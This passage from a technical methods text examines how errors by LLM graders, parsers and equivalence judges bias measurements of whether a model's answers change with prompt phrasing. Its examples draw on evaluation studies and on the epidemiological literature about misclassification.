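The last column is more informative because it isolates one kind of error. When all the answers to a question mean the same thing, a judge cannot falsely merge them, so every disagreement is a false split. GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated about 20% of these pairs and DeBERTa about 11%, even though the questions called for answers of only a few words. Those models are small or old by now, but GPT-5.4 also made more false splits than false merges in the test described earlier. All these tests are small or rely on one annotator, but equivalence judges seem to err towards splitting, which lowers agreement rates and raises entropy.

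### Graders that sort answers

A model grader sorts answers into categories that the researcher chose in advance. It may label each answer directly, for instance as "yes", "no" or "refusal", or compare it with a reference answer and output "correct" or "incorrect". In the second design, the grader doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself. Hoche and colleagues, for example, told their grader to decide only whether an answer matched the reference, even if the grader would have answered differently.

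The grader's output is also text, so a parser has to read it. McCabe and colleagues had a model rate the match between an answer and the reference from 0 to 100, and asked it to put the number between tags because earlier researchers had found some ratings hard to extract. Graders can still fail to give a usable label. In one study discussed below, a version of Claude Sonnet refused about 25% of requests to compare the relevance of two passages and gave a malformed reply to another 22%. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat missing labels from the grader as well as missing answers from the tested model.

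Graders can come close to human labels when the categories are clear-cut. Liao and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rate the sentiment of responses about companies from 1 to 5, and checked 100 of the ratings against two human annotators. When they reduced the scale to positive and negative, the grader agreed with the humans 91.5% of the time. Most disagreements were about responses near the middle of the scale. Consistency tests contain many such responses if models hedge on the question.

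Smaller trained classifiers are an alternative that needs less compute, but it isn't clear that they improve on a parser. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, collected about 2,000 responses to a psychological questionnaire, school science questions and a harder, more varied set of exam questions. Annotators matched each response to one of the listed options, or to "none" if it contained no valid choice or more than one. The researchers then fine-tuned small BERT-family models on more than 35,000 examples and compared them with a simple rule that picks the option with the largest share of its words in the response.

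The simple rule did best overall. The classifier built on RoBERTa, the largest model tested, matched the human label for 90% of questionnaire responses, 83% of science responses and 65% of exam responses. Several versions of the classifier never recognised a "none" response in the science and exam sets, and all the methods did worse on long-winded responses.

These results seem to contradict those of Yu and colleagues, whose trained extractors clearly beat regexes. The training data may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues trained on real, labelled responses, while Stroligo and colleagues mostly filled handwritten templates with answer options and had a model paraphrase the results. The task Stroligo and colleagues used also suited word matching, because the tested models had seen the list of options and usually repeated one of them. The rule would find no match for an answer like "Absolutely",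 which shares no words with any option. Stroligo and colleagues recommend neural models for open-ended answers, but they didn't test large language models as graders.

Their annotators also disagreed on slightly under 10% of responses, which the researchers discarded. Discarding them makes every method look more accurate than it would be on a full set of responses. Some of the remaining labels were also debatable. For example, if the option is "3. sometimes" and the response is just "(3)", an annotator could reasonably call it a match or a mismatch.

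### Random and systematic errors

A model grader can give different verdicts on the same answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, showed two OpenAI models 29 pairs of responses and asked them 50 times which response in each pair was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The median was only 4 to 6%, because the instability was concentrated in a few pairs. In 28% of pairs, more than 20% of the verdicts went against the majority. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

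Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, and the two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are old. Judging whether an answer means "yes" is usually easier than choosing between two good essays, so 13.6% is probably too high an estimate for a consistency test. A consistency test is still likely to show the same pattern, with stable verdicts on most answers and near-random verdicts on a few borderline ones.

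Repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict removes this kind of noise. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 runs 95% of the time. But the 50-run majority is only the grader's most common verdict, and it can be wrong. Suppose that a grader labels "Absolutely, it pays for itself within months" correctly in 80% of runs, but labels "Yes, if you type for several hours a day" correctly in only 20%, because it tends to treat conditions as hedges. If the runs are independent, repetition has opposite effects on the two answers:

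| Number of runs | Majority correct on the first answer | Majority correct on the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 11 | 99% | 1% |

The first answer has random error and the second has systematic error. A researcher who sees only the labels will see that both became more stable, but must compare the labels with a human reader's to tell the two kinds of error apart.

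The wording of the grader's instructions is one source of systematic error. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 models on 880 items. Each model judged an item twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded instruction that asked for the same decision. To separate the effect of wording from run-to-run noise, the study subtracted the agreement between judgments made with identical instructions from the agreement between judgments made with different wordings. The table shows some of the results for judging whether a statement is factually correct, the task closest to yes/no labelling.

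| Judge | Agreement with itself, same instruction | Agreement with itself, reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.2% | 98.0% |

Llama 3 8B gives almost perfectly consistent verdicts when the same prompt is repeated, but it changes more than one in ten when the instruction changes from "factually correct" to "accurate" or something similar. The newer models in the table are much less sensitive. Averaged over the judges with reliable enough repeats, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on factual correctness, 4.5 on which response people preferred, 3.4 on which passage was more relevant and 18.1 on rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the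 same company, only the effects on correctness and coherence clearly exceeded the two-point threshold they had set. Coherence remained the least stable task even when they reduced its scale to two values, so the vagueness of the criterion probably contributes to the instability, along with the number of options.

These figures depend on the reworded instructions asking for the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that each pair used the same labels and didn't reverse the question, but no independent judge confirmed that the meanings matched. The same problem arises with the phrasings used in consistency tests.

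A consistency test normally uses one grader prompt throughout, but many grader prompts include the question that the tested model answered, as Farquhar and colleagues' entailment prompt does. If the researcher inserts phrasing A when grading answers to A and phrasing B when grading answers to B, the grader's prompt changes too, and part of any difference in labels could come from the grader's sensitivity to wording. It is safer to insert the same version of the question every time. Grading all the answers with several differently worded prompts and averaging the results can also reduce errors that depend on a particular wording.

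### Errors that judges share

Using several models as graders should help with errors that only one of them makes. If nine graders each label 80% of answers correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. But independence is a strong assumption. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli of nine frontier judges from seven model families, whose errors overlapped so much that the nine together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

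Chejarla measured such overlap in eight models answering MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. The models' average accuracy was about 80%. Chejarla paired each model with one from another company. When the first model was wrong, the second picked the same wrong option 44% of the time, compared with about 6% expected if their errors were unrelated. A second sample from the same model at a temperature of 0.8 repeated the wrong option 72% of the time. A different model is therefore a better check than another run of the same one, but it is far from independent.

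The reasons probably apply to grading too. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Models from the same company also share training methods, which is why Bellibatlu and colleagues treat companies, not individual models, as the independent units in their statistics. Graders in a panel usually receive the same prompt, so an unclear definition of "yes" misleads them all. Some answers are also easy to misread. For example, a sentence that lists four drawbacks before recommending touch-typing looks like a no to any reader who gives the drawbacks too much weight.

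Agreement between graders is thus limited evidence that they are right. The three-out-of-four rule that Faghih and colleagues use filters out many of the errors that graders make individually, but not those that three or four of them share. Disagreement is more informative because at least one grader must be wrong, so the answers graders disagree on are a good place to start checking by hand. Checking only those answers would miss errors that all the graders share.

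### Changes that coarse categories hide

Even a grader that never makes a mistake can miss inconsistency if its categories are too broad. A correct/incorrect grader can't detect a change from one wrong answer to another, as with the maths answers 12 and 15 mentioned earlier.

How often this happens depends on how many questions the model gets wrong and how many wrong answers are available. Chejarla asked eight models each question with two prompts. For MMLU, the second prompt reworded the instruction and reversed the order of the options. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with free-text answers, it also asked the model to name the fact it was relying on. These changes go beyond a simple rewording, but they show what a correctness grader would miss. Multiplying out Chejarla's averages gives these approximate results per 100 questions:

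| Answer under the two prompts | MMLU | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 84 | 39 |
| Right, then a different answer | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong, then right | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 3 | 49 |

On MMLU, the answer changed on about 16 questions in 100, and a correct/incorrect grader would detect about 13 of those changes. On NQ-Open, the answer changed on about 61 questions in 100, and the grader would detect at most 12 of those changes. The NQ-Open result exaggerates the hidden inconsistency, because Chejarla compared those answers by exact match, and some of the "different" answers must be rewordings of the same answer. But the models got about three-quarters of these questions wrong, so one wrong answer could often replace another.

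The categories in the running example can hide changes as well. "Not yes" covers both a no and a refusal to answer, so a model that answers no to phrasing A and refuses to answer phrasing B would look consistent. That is fine for measuring how often the model recommends touch-typing, but not for testing whether wording affects its behaviour. It is best to have the grader record the finest categories that might matter, including the content of wrong answers, and to combine them afterwards, because separating categories that were recorded as one means grading the answers again.

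## How labelling errors change a comparison of two phrasings

A researcher who knows how often a labeller is wrong can calculate how its labels will differ from the truth. Suppose the labeller in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. On average, 280 of the 400 answers to phrasing A mean "yes", and the labeller marks 252 of these "yes". It also wrongly marks 6 of the other 120 answers "yes". The total is 258 yeses, a share of 0.645, although the true share is 0.70.

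### The observed share

Write π for the true share of "yes" answers and p for the share of "yes" labels that the researcher should expect. Correct labels and false alarms both contribute to p:

p = (sensitivity × π) + (1 − specificity)(1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives a simpler form, in which J is Youden's J:

p = (1 − specificity) + J × π

For this labeller, p = 0.05 + 0.85π. If the model never answered "yes", the labeller would still mark 5% of answers as "yes", and if the model always answered "yes", the labeller would mark 90% that way. The two kinds of error cancel when the true share of yeses is one third. The labeller overcounts yeses below that share and undercounts them above it, so a poor labeller can look unbiased if it is checked at only one true share.

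With more than two categories, the calculation uses the whole confusion matrix. Let π_i be the true share of category i, and M_ij the probability that the labeller gives label j to an answer in category i. The expected share of label j is then

p_j = Σ_i π_i M_ij

or p = πM in matrix notation, where p and π are rows of shares. Each label collects the correctly labelled answers from its own category and some strays from the others.

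### Equal error rates shrink real differences

If the labeller has the same sensitivity and specificity for both phrasings, the constant term cancels when the researcher subtracts one share from the other:

p_A − p_B = J × (π_A − π_B)

If the two true shares are equal, the expected shares of "yes" labels are therefore equal too, however inaccurate the labeller is. A real difference shrinks to J times its true size. For example, true shares of 0.70 and 0.60 appear as 0.645 and 0.56, so a gap of 0.10 becomes 0.085.

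Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades to compare disease rates. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), found it somewhat reassuring because errors of this kind make a comparison conservative. They also point out that the group with the higher rate still shows the higher rate as long as each error rate is below 50%.

These labelling errors reduce the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. To detect the gap between 0.70 and 0.60 with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about 353 answers to each phrasing with perfect labels and about 516 with this labeller, or 46% more. Most of the increase arises because the errors shrink the gap to 85% of its true size, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap (1/0.85² is 1.38). The rest arises because the observed shares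 are closer to one half, where yes/no counts vary more.

The required sample size grows with the inverse square of J, so it rises quickly as labelling gets worse. The two judges that Collot and colleagues compared had J values of 0.61 and 0.49, which would multiply the required sample by roughly 2.7 and 4.2. In epidemiology, very unreliable measurements can require a sample 50 or more times as large, according to *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020).

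Bross (1954) examined how misclassification affects the usual significance tests for two-by-two tables, and Mote and Anderson (1965) studied its effect on chi-square tests of categorical data. Wang and Gustafson (2014), in *On the Impact of Misclassification in an Ordinal Exposure Variable*, credit Bross with the finding that misclassification reduces power. They add that the test remains valid when error rates are equal, although the estimated size of the difference is wrong. A researcher who only wants to know whether the phrasing matters can therefore trust a small p-value from a mediocre labeller, provided the error rates are equal for both phrasings.

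Labelling errors can shrink the ratio of two shares much more than the difference between them, especially for rare categories. Suppose that a model refuses to answer 4% of the time under one phrasing and 2% under the other, and that the labeller catches every refusal but also flags 5% of ordinary answers. The observed refusal rates are 8.8% and 6.9%, so a doubling looks like an increase of about 28%. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows that low sensitivity alone leaves the ratio unchanged if specificity is perfect. In one of its examples, from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), the labels had the same J of 0.85 as the running example. Correcting for the errors raised the difference in response rates between drug and placebo from 0.34 to about 0.40, and their ratio from 3.5 to 18.8.

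The shrinkage also holds only on average. IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, warns that chance can still push a single study's result away from zero. With 400 answers to each phrasing, the observed gap will average 0.085 but will exceed the true gap of 0.10 about one time in three. If researchers report only statistically significant gaps, those gaps will average about 0.10 with 400 answers to each phrasing and about 0.18 with 100. So it is unsafe to assume that a published gap understates the true gap just because the labeller was imperfect.

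### Unequal error rates create false differences

Suppose that phrasing B produces longer answers. These are harder to label, so the labeller's sensitivity falls to 0.80 for B, while its specificity stays at 0.95. The true share of "yes" answers is still 0.70 under both phrasings. On average, the labeller correctly marks 224 of the 280 "yes" answers to B and, as before, wrongly marks 6 "no" answers as "yes". B's share of "yes" labels is 230/400, or 0.575, compared with 0.645 for A.

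The model is perfectly consistent, but the labels show a gap of seven percentage points. The table gives the expected z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) and the chance that a standard test finds a significant difference at the 5% level.

| Answers to each phrasing | Expected z | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 89% |
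| 2,000 | 4.5 | more than 99% |

With perfect labels, or with equal error rates, the last column would be about 5% in every row. Larger samples strengthen the false finding here, although they normally protect against false findings that arise by chance. As van Smeden and colleagues explain, more data bring an estimate closer to the value implied by the error-prone measurements, which may be far from the true one.

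A ten-point fall in sensitivity is probably large for a mild rewording. A three-point fall would produce a false gap of only 2.1 points, and the researcher would need about 4,200 answers to each phrasing before the expected z reached 2. But large samples are easy to collect from a language model. Acharyya and colleagues collected 168,700 answers per wording for their yes/no question. In a free-text test of that size, a fall of half a point would be enough for the expected z to reach 2.

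When the true shares are equal, the false gap depends on the differences between the error rates:

p_B − p_A = π × (sensitivity_B − sensitivity_A) − (1 − π) × (specificity_B − specificity_A)

Differences in sensitivity between the two phrasings matter most when most answers mean "yes", but when few do, as with refusals, even a small difference in specificity matters more.

A labeller's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In the example, the labeller correctly labels 91.5% of the answers to A and 84.5% of the answers to B, or 88% overall. Another labeller with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 for both phrasings would also be 88% accurate, but it would produce no false gap. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), citing Bross and later epidemiologists, argues that when model graders are used to compare groups, the bias comes from the difference in signed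 error between the groups. The paper therefore treats a grader as valid only for a particular outcome, pair of prompts, target population and sampling plan.

Equal accuracy for both phrasings doesn't rule out a false gap either. Suppose the labeller's sensitivity for B were 0.95 and its specificity 0.833. Its accuracy for B would be 91.5%, the same as for A. But most of its errors for A would be missed yeses, while most of its errors for B would be false yeses, so B's share would appear as 0.715. The false gap would again be seven points, but in the opposite direction.

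### Hidden and reversed differences

Unequal error rates can also hide a real inconsistency. In the next table, B's true share varies while A's stays at 0.70, which gives A a labelled share of 0.645. The labeller's sensitivity is again 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B.

| True share under B | Real change from A | Share of "yes" labels under B | Apparent change from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.538 | −0.11 |
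| 0.70 | none | 0.575 | −0.07 |
| 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.613 | −0.03 |
| 0.793 | +0.09 | 0.645 | none |
| 0.85 | +0.15 | 0.688 | +0.04 |

If phrasing B raised the true share of yeses from 0.70 to about 0.79, the lower sensitivity would cancel the rise. A test with perfect labels and 400 answers to each phrasing would detect the rise about 86% of the time. With these labels, the test would report a difference about 5% of the time, however many answers the researcher collected. A smaller rise, to 0.75, would appear as a fall in the measured share.

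Power calculations that assume equal error rates can thus be far too optimistic. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues (1980), in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, warned that power may change dramatically if sensitivity and specificity shift even slightly along with the true rate. Such shifts seem likely in consistency tests, because a phrasing that moves a model towards "yes" may also change how firmly it says so.

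Rosenman, Friedberg and Baiocchi (2021), in *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics*, describe a similar problem in a trial of a programme to prevent sexual violence against girls in Nairobi. They treat the tendency to underreport violence as a fixed trait of each participant. If girls whose experience the programme could change are more likely than others to underreport, the trial will underestimate the programme's effect by more than the overall rate of underreporting would suggest.

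In a consistency test, the answers most likely to change with the phrasing may also be the hardest to label. Suppose B raises the true share of yeses from 0.60 to 0.70, and all the additional yeses are hedged, such as "Probably worth it". If the labeller marks only half of these as "yes", and would have marked 5% of the noes they replaced as "yes", the observed gap is 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.045. At the labeller's usual J of 0.85, the expected gap would be 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085.

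### Why a fixed labeller can have unequal error rates

A parser's error rates can differ between phrasings even though it applies the same rules to every answer. Its sensitivity is an average over all the ways a model expresses "yes", and a different phrasing can change how often the model uses each of them.

For example, suppose that a labeller correctly marks 95% of short, direct yeses and 70% of long, conditional ones, whichever phrasing produced them. If the long kind makes up 20% of the "yes" answers to A and 60% of those to B, the sensitivities are:

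- A: (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.70) = 0.90
- B: (0.40 × 0.95) + (0.60 × 0.70) = 0.80

These rates produced the false gap above, even though the labeller treated both phrasings the same way. The same thing happens with medical instruments. Walter and Irwig (1988) note in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that the error rates of mammography may depend on a woman's age, because breast tissue changes in mass and density, though the device is the same for everyone.

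Model graders are also much less accurate on some answers than on others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), graders with a basic prompt correctly classified 96.6% of all items as accurate or inaccurate, but only 61.8% of those marked as ambiguous. The ambiguous items made up roughly 8% of the total but accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. More detailed prompts with examples raised accuracy on these items only to about 66%. If one phrasing doubled the proportion of ambiguous answers from 8% to 16%, the error rate would rise from about 3.4% to 6.5%, even with the same grader and grading prompt.

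Unusual wording can cause grading errors even when the meaning is clear. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, found that its best graders occasionally rejected correct answers to competition mathematics problems because the answers used uncommon notation or derivations. A phrasing that prompts a more technical style could therefore lead the grader to reject a larger share of correct answers, even if the model's mathematics is no worse.

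Merging categories can also make error rates unequal, even when the grader errs equally often on both phrasings. Suppose a grader rates how strongly each answer recommends touch-typing, from 1 to 5, and the researcher counts 4 and 5 as "yes". For both phrasings, the grader gives one point too few to 20% of the answers at every rating above 1. Among answers that should count as "yes", only those that deserve a 4 can fall below the cut-off. They make up 20% of the true "yes" answers to A and 80% of those to B, so the sensitivity is 0.96 for A and 0.84 for B. Van Smeden and colleagues describe the same effect when epidemiologists divide a continuous measurement into categories.

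### Same strings or same meanings

Suppose a labeller sees only the text of each answer, not which phrasing produced it. If any given string is as likely under one phrasing as under the other, the same is true of any given label. A test on the labels at the 5% level will then give a false alarm about 5% of the time, however bad the labeller is. This holds even for a rule that labels an answer "yes" if it contains an even number of letters. Blind labelling therefore gives a valid test of whether the two sets of strings come from the same distribution.

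The same logic applies to permutation tests on clusters of the pooled answers. If the string distributions are identical, every reshuffling of the answers between the phrasings is as likely as the actual arrangement, so clustering errors don't invalidate the test. But the clustering must also be blind to which phrasing produced each answer. Greedy clustering depends on the order of the answers, so the pooled answers have to be shuffled first.

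A consistency test is supposed to compare meanings. If two equivalent phrasings produce the same distribution of strings, they also produce the same distribution of meanings, but the meanings can match even when the strings don't. For example, a model could recommend touch-typing 70% of the time under both phrasings but give chattier answers under one of them. A blind labeller that makes more mistakes on chatty answers would then produce different label distributions for the two phrasings.

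With 2,000 answers to each phrasing in the running example, the observed gap would probably exceed the gap in every one of 9,999 random reshufflings. The p-value would then be 0.0001, the smallest possible with that many reshufflings. This result would be correct as a test of strings, because the phrasings did lead to different text. The researcher would be wrong only to conclude that the model's recommendation depends on the phrasing.

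For a blind test to be valid for meanings too, the labeller's error rates must be the same for both phrasings. A perfect labeller meets this condition. An imperfect one also meets it if, among answers with the same meaning, both phrasings produce the same mix of wordings, or mixes that differ only in ways that don't affect the labeller. For example, a parser that looks for "yes" gives "Yes, it is" and "Yes, it's worth it" the same label. The permutation procedure can't check whether the error rates are equal because it uses only the labels or clusters.

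Epidemiologists make a similar mistake when they assume that error rates must be equal if the person taking the measurements doesn't know the outcome. Van Smeden and colleagues list this assumption among five common myths. In one of their examples, people with a strong family history of a disease remember that history more accurately and are also more likely to develop the disease. Their reports therefore have different error rates from other people's, even though researchers collect the reports before anyone becomes ill.

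Blind labelling is still worth doing where possible, because a grader that is shown the phrasing could label identical answers differently. The test would then not be valid even as a test of whether the two phrasings produce different strings. But blind labelling works only if the same string means the same thing under both phrasings. If one phrasing were "Is learning to touch-type as an adult a waste of time?", a plain "Yes" would be a recommendation against learning. The labeller would need to be shown which question the model had answered, or the researcher would need to reverse the labels for that phrasing.

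### Three or more categories

If labelling error rates are the same for both phrasings, the errors can only shrink the difference between the phrasings when there are two categories. With three or more, the errors can create a difference in one category even while shrinking the overall difference.

Suppose that the researcher divides "not yes" into "no" and "it depends", and that phrasing B turns many yeses into noes without changing how often the model says that it depends. The labeller has the same confusion matrix for both phrasings, and its main weakness is that it treats many conditional yeses as "it depends":

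| Meaning | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "no" | Labelled "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| It depends | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the true shares by this matrix gives the expected shares of each label:

| Category | True share, A | True share, B | Labelled share, A | Labelled share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.515 | 0.32 |
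| No | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.145 | 0.40 |
| It depends | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The true share of "it depends" is 0.20 under both phrasings, but the labelled share is six percentage points lower under B because the labeller mistakes some yeses for "it depends" and A has more yeses. With 1,000 answers to each phrasing, this false difference would have an expected z of about 2.9.

The total difference between the two distributions has still shrunk. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across categories, is 0.30 for the true shares and 0.255 for the labels. Equal error rates can never increase this distance. If δ_i is the true difference in category i, the observed difference in label j is Σ_i δ_i M_ij. Its absolute value is at most Σ_i |δ_i| M_ij, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Each row of the confusion matrix adds up to one, so summing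 over all the labels gives at most Σ_i |δ_i|.

If the true distributions are identical, every δ_i is zero, and so is every expected difference between the labels. Equal error rates therefore can't make a consistent model look inconsistent in any category, though they can mislead a researcher about which categories a real inconsistency affects.

Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, found this effect in a simulation that added random error to real blood-test readings from 126 infected and 656 uninfected cattle and water buffalo. Fosgate sorted the results into four bands and compared how common each band was in the two groups. In the original data, infected animals were 0.675 times as likely as uninfected ones to fall in the second-lowest band. The added error lowered this ratio to between 0.24 and 0.43, which exaggerated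 the difference. In the next band up, the original ratio was 3.32, but four of the six kinds of error pushed it below 1 and reversed the comparison. Most uninfected animals had readings in the lowest band, and if error moves even a small fraction of them into a small neighbouring band, they can outnumber the animals already there.

A test of all the categories together doesn't have this weakness. Wang and Gustafson proved that, in the equal-variance case, equal error rates never increase the power of a general test for a difference across several categories, whether or not the categories have an order. A researcher who finds a difference in one category should therefore check the overall test before concluding that the model is inconsistent, and read some of the answers to see what changed.

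The result doesn't extend to tests for a linear trend across ordered categories, such as ratings of how strongly an answer recommends something. In one of Wang and Gustafson's simulations, misclassification raised the power of a trend test from 80% to 92.7%. They couldn't fully characterise when this happens, and they advise against adding errors on purpose.

### Errors that repeat with the same words

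Language models often give the same short answer many times. A parser that mislabels "Absolutely." makes the same error every time, so 50 copies of this answer produce 50 errors.

Suppose two labellers never mistake another answer for a "yes". The first misses 10% of "yes" answers, independently of their wording. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for every phrasing, so it can shrink a difference between phrasings but can't create one. The second always misses "Absolutely." but labels every other "yes" answer correctly. If "Absolutely." makes up 5% of the "yes" answers to phrasing A and 20% of those to phrasing B, the second labeller's sensitivity is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B. If the true share of "yes" answers is 0.70 for both phrasings, the measured shares are 0.665 and 0.56, a false gap of 10.5 percentage points. The second labeller can still be more accurate on average across many questions, because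 the model may never answer "Absolutely." to most of them.

Collecting more answers to the same two phrasings only makes the estimated frequency of "Absolutely." more precise. Adding questions can help if the parser's errors favour one phrasing on some questions and the other phrasing on the rest. If the false gaps average zero across questions and have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average over 100 questions will usually be within one point of zero. But a researcher who averages the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction, would still find about four points of apparent inconsistency. Averaging also doesn't remove a tendency that the questions share, such as lower sensitivity to long answers when one style of phrasing always draws longer answers.

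Additional graders may repeat the errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) checked the verdicts of three language-model graders on 84 items that a specialised decision model had got wrong with high confidence. The graders repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible reading is that the grading criterion clearly points to one answer on those items, so every grader given the same text reaches that answer even though the human label differs. On such items, either the criterion or the human label may need review.

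## How judging errors change agreement rates, flip rates and entropy

The errors of an equivalence judge affect the agreement rate, the share of answer pairs with the same meaning, and everything calculated from it.

### The observed agreement rate

Let s be the probability that the judge matches two answers with the same meaning, and f the probability that it matches two answers with different meanings. Correct matches and false merges both count as agreement:

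observed agreement = s × true agreement + f × (1 − true agreement)

This is the same as f + (s − f) × true agreement, where s − f is the judge's Youden's J.

Suppose a model gives answers with the same meaning every time, whatever the phrasing. A judge with s = 0.95 will match only 95% of the pairs, so the model will look inconsistent on the other 5%. A researcher who tests the hypothesis that the model's answers never differ in meaning will reject it after a single "different" verdict. If the judge's errors are independent, 59 pairs are enough for a 95% chance of at least one such verdict.

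A model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same question, so "no disagreement" is the wrong hypothesis even with a perfect judge. In the running example, two answers both mean "yes" 49% of the time and both mean "not yes" 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time, whether they come from one phrasing of the question or two. They disagree the other 42% of the time because of ordinary variation between samples.

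A flip rate is one minus an agreement rate, so the same errors affect it:

observed flip rate = (1 − s) + (s − f) × true flip rate

The next table applies this to two judges. The first has s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The second has s = 0.871 and f = 0.032, which were GPT-5.4's error rates on pairs from reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 would probably do better on short answers.

| True flip rate | Observed, first judge | False flips among them | Observed, GPT-5.4 | False flips among them |
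|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | all | 12.9% | all |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 17.1% | 72% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 32% | 21.3% | 54% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 17% | 29.6% | 35% |

Judging errors make up a larger share of reported flips when the model is more consistent, so flip rates are least trustworthy for the most consistent models.

### Agreement within one phrasing as a baseline

The usual remedy is to test whether answers to different phrasings agree less often than answers to the same phrasing. The researcher averages the agreement rates within phrasing A and within phrasing B, then subtracts the agreement rate between answers to A and answers to B. With perfect judging, the expected gap is half the sum of the squared differences between the two phrasings' true shares of answers in each category. For two categories, this is the square of the difference in the share of "yes" answers.

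The agreement gap is therefore zero when the two distributions of meaning are the same and positive otherwise, but it is small. For example, true shares of 0.70 and 0.60 give a gap of only 0.01.

The comparison needs the within-phrasing baselines for both A and B. Suppose the true shares are 0.70 under A and 0.90 under B. Agreement is then 0.58 within A, 0.82 within B and 0.66 between them. If A were the only baseline, answers to different phrasings would seem to agree more often than answers to the same phrasing. The average of the two baselines is 0.70, which gives the correct gap of 0.04.

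If s and f are the same for pairs within a phrasing and pairs between phrasings, the judge's errors cancel up to a factor:

observed gap = (s − f) × true gap

A consistent model then has an expected gap of zero, however poor the judge is. Judging errors shrink a real gap, as they did for labelled shares.

Researchers can also calculate agreement from category labels, counting two answers as the same if they have the same label. The measured gap is then J² times the true gap, because it is the square of a difference that labelling errors shrink to J times its true size. With the labeller from the running example (J = 0.85), a true gap of 0.01 is measured as about 0.007.

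### When the baseline fails

Suppose the model is consistent, giving 70% "yes" and 30% "not yes" answers under both phrasings, and f is always 0.05. Suppose also that the judge matches 95% of same-meaning pairs within a phrasing but only 90% of those between phrasings.

- Within: (0.95 × 0.58) + (0.05 × 0.42) = 0.572
- Between: (0.90 × 0.58) + (0.05 × 0.42) = 0.543

The false gap is about 0.03. With equal error rates, the shares of "yes" would have to differ by 18 percentage points to produce a gap this large. With 400 answers to each phrasing, chance seldom produces a gap above 0.005, so the false gap would look like overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

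The false gap for a consistent model is the true agreement rate times the fall in s, plus the true disagreement rate times the fall in f. A judge that is stricter with pairs from different phrasings will usually have both a lower s and a lower f for those pairs. If f also fell from 0.05 to 0.02 in the example, the false gap would grow to about 0.04.

Error rates can differ in this way even if the judge isn't shown which phrasing produced an answer. Suppose that 20% of the answers to A and 60% of the answers to B are long, regardless of what they mean. Mixed pairs, with one short and one long answer, then make up 40% of within-phrasing pairs, averaged over A and B, and 56% of between-phrasing pairs. A two-way entailment test tends to mark mixed pairs as different in meaning. If the judge matches 98% of same-meaning pairs of similar length but only 78% of mixed ones, s is 0.90 within phrasings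 and 0.868 between them. The false gap is then nearly 0.02.

Differences in style do this when the judge is less likely to match answers whose styles differ, because such pairs are more common between phrasings than within one. If each long answer instead lowered the chance of a match by the same amount, whatever the judge compared it with, the average of the two baselines would account for the effect.

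Identical strings cause a similar problem. A judge almost always matches a text with an exact copy of itself. On average, exact copies are at least as common within phrasings as between them, and more common if the two phrasings produce different distributions of strings. With deterministic decoding, nearly every within-phrasing pair consists of exact copies, so the baseline is close to 100% and can't be used to estimate how often the judge splits two different wordings of one answer. A flip-rate study of this kind needs another estimate of s, such as one from human-labelled pairs.

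### Measures that ask whether any answer differs

Some studies collect answers to many phrasings of a question and call the model inconsistent if any answer differs from the rest. This magnifies labelling errors because one wrong label is enough to make a consistent model look inconsistent. If a model gives nine answers with the same meaning, and a labeller independently gets each one wrong 2% of the time, all nine labels are right with probability 0.98⁹, or 83%. The model appears to disagree with itself on the other 17% of questions.

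| Answers per question | 1% label error | 2% label error | 5% label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 9 | 9% | 17% | 37% |
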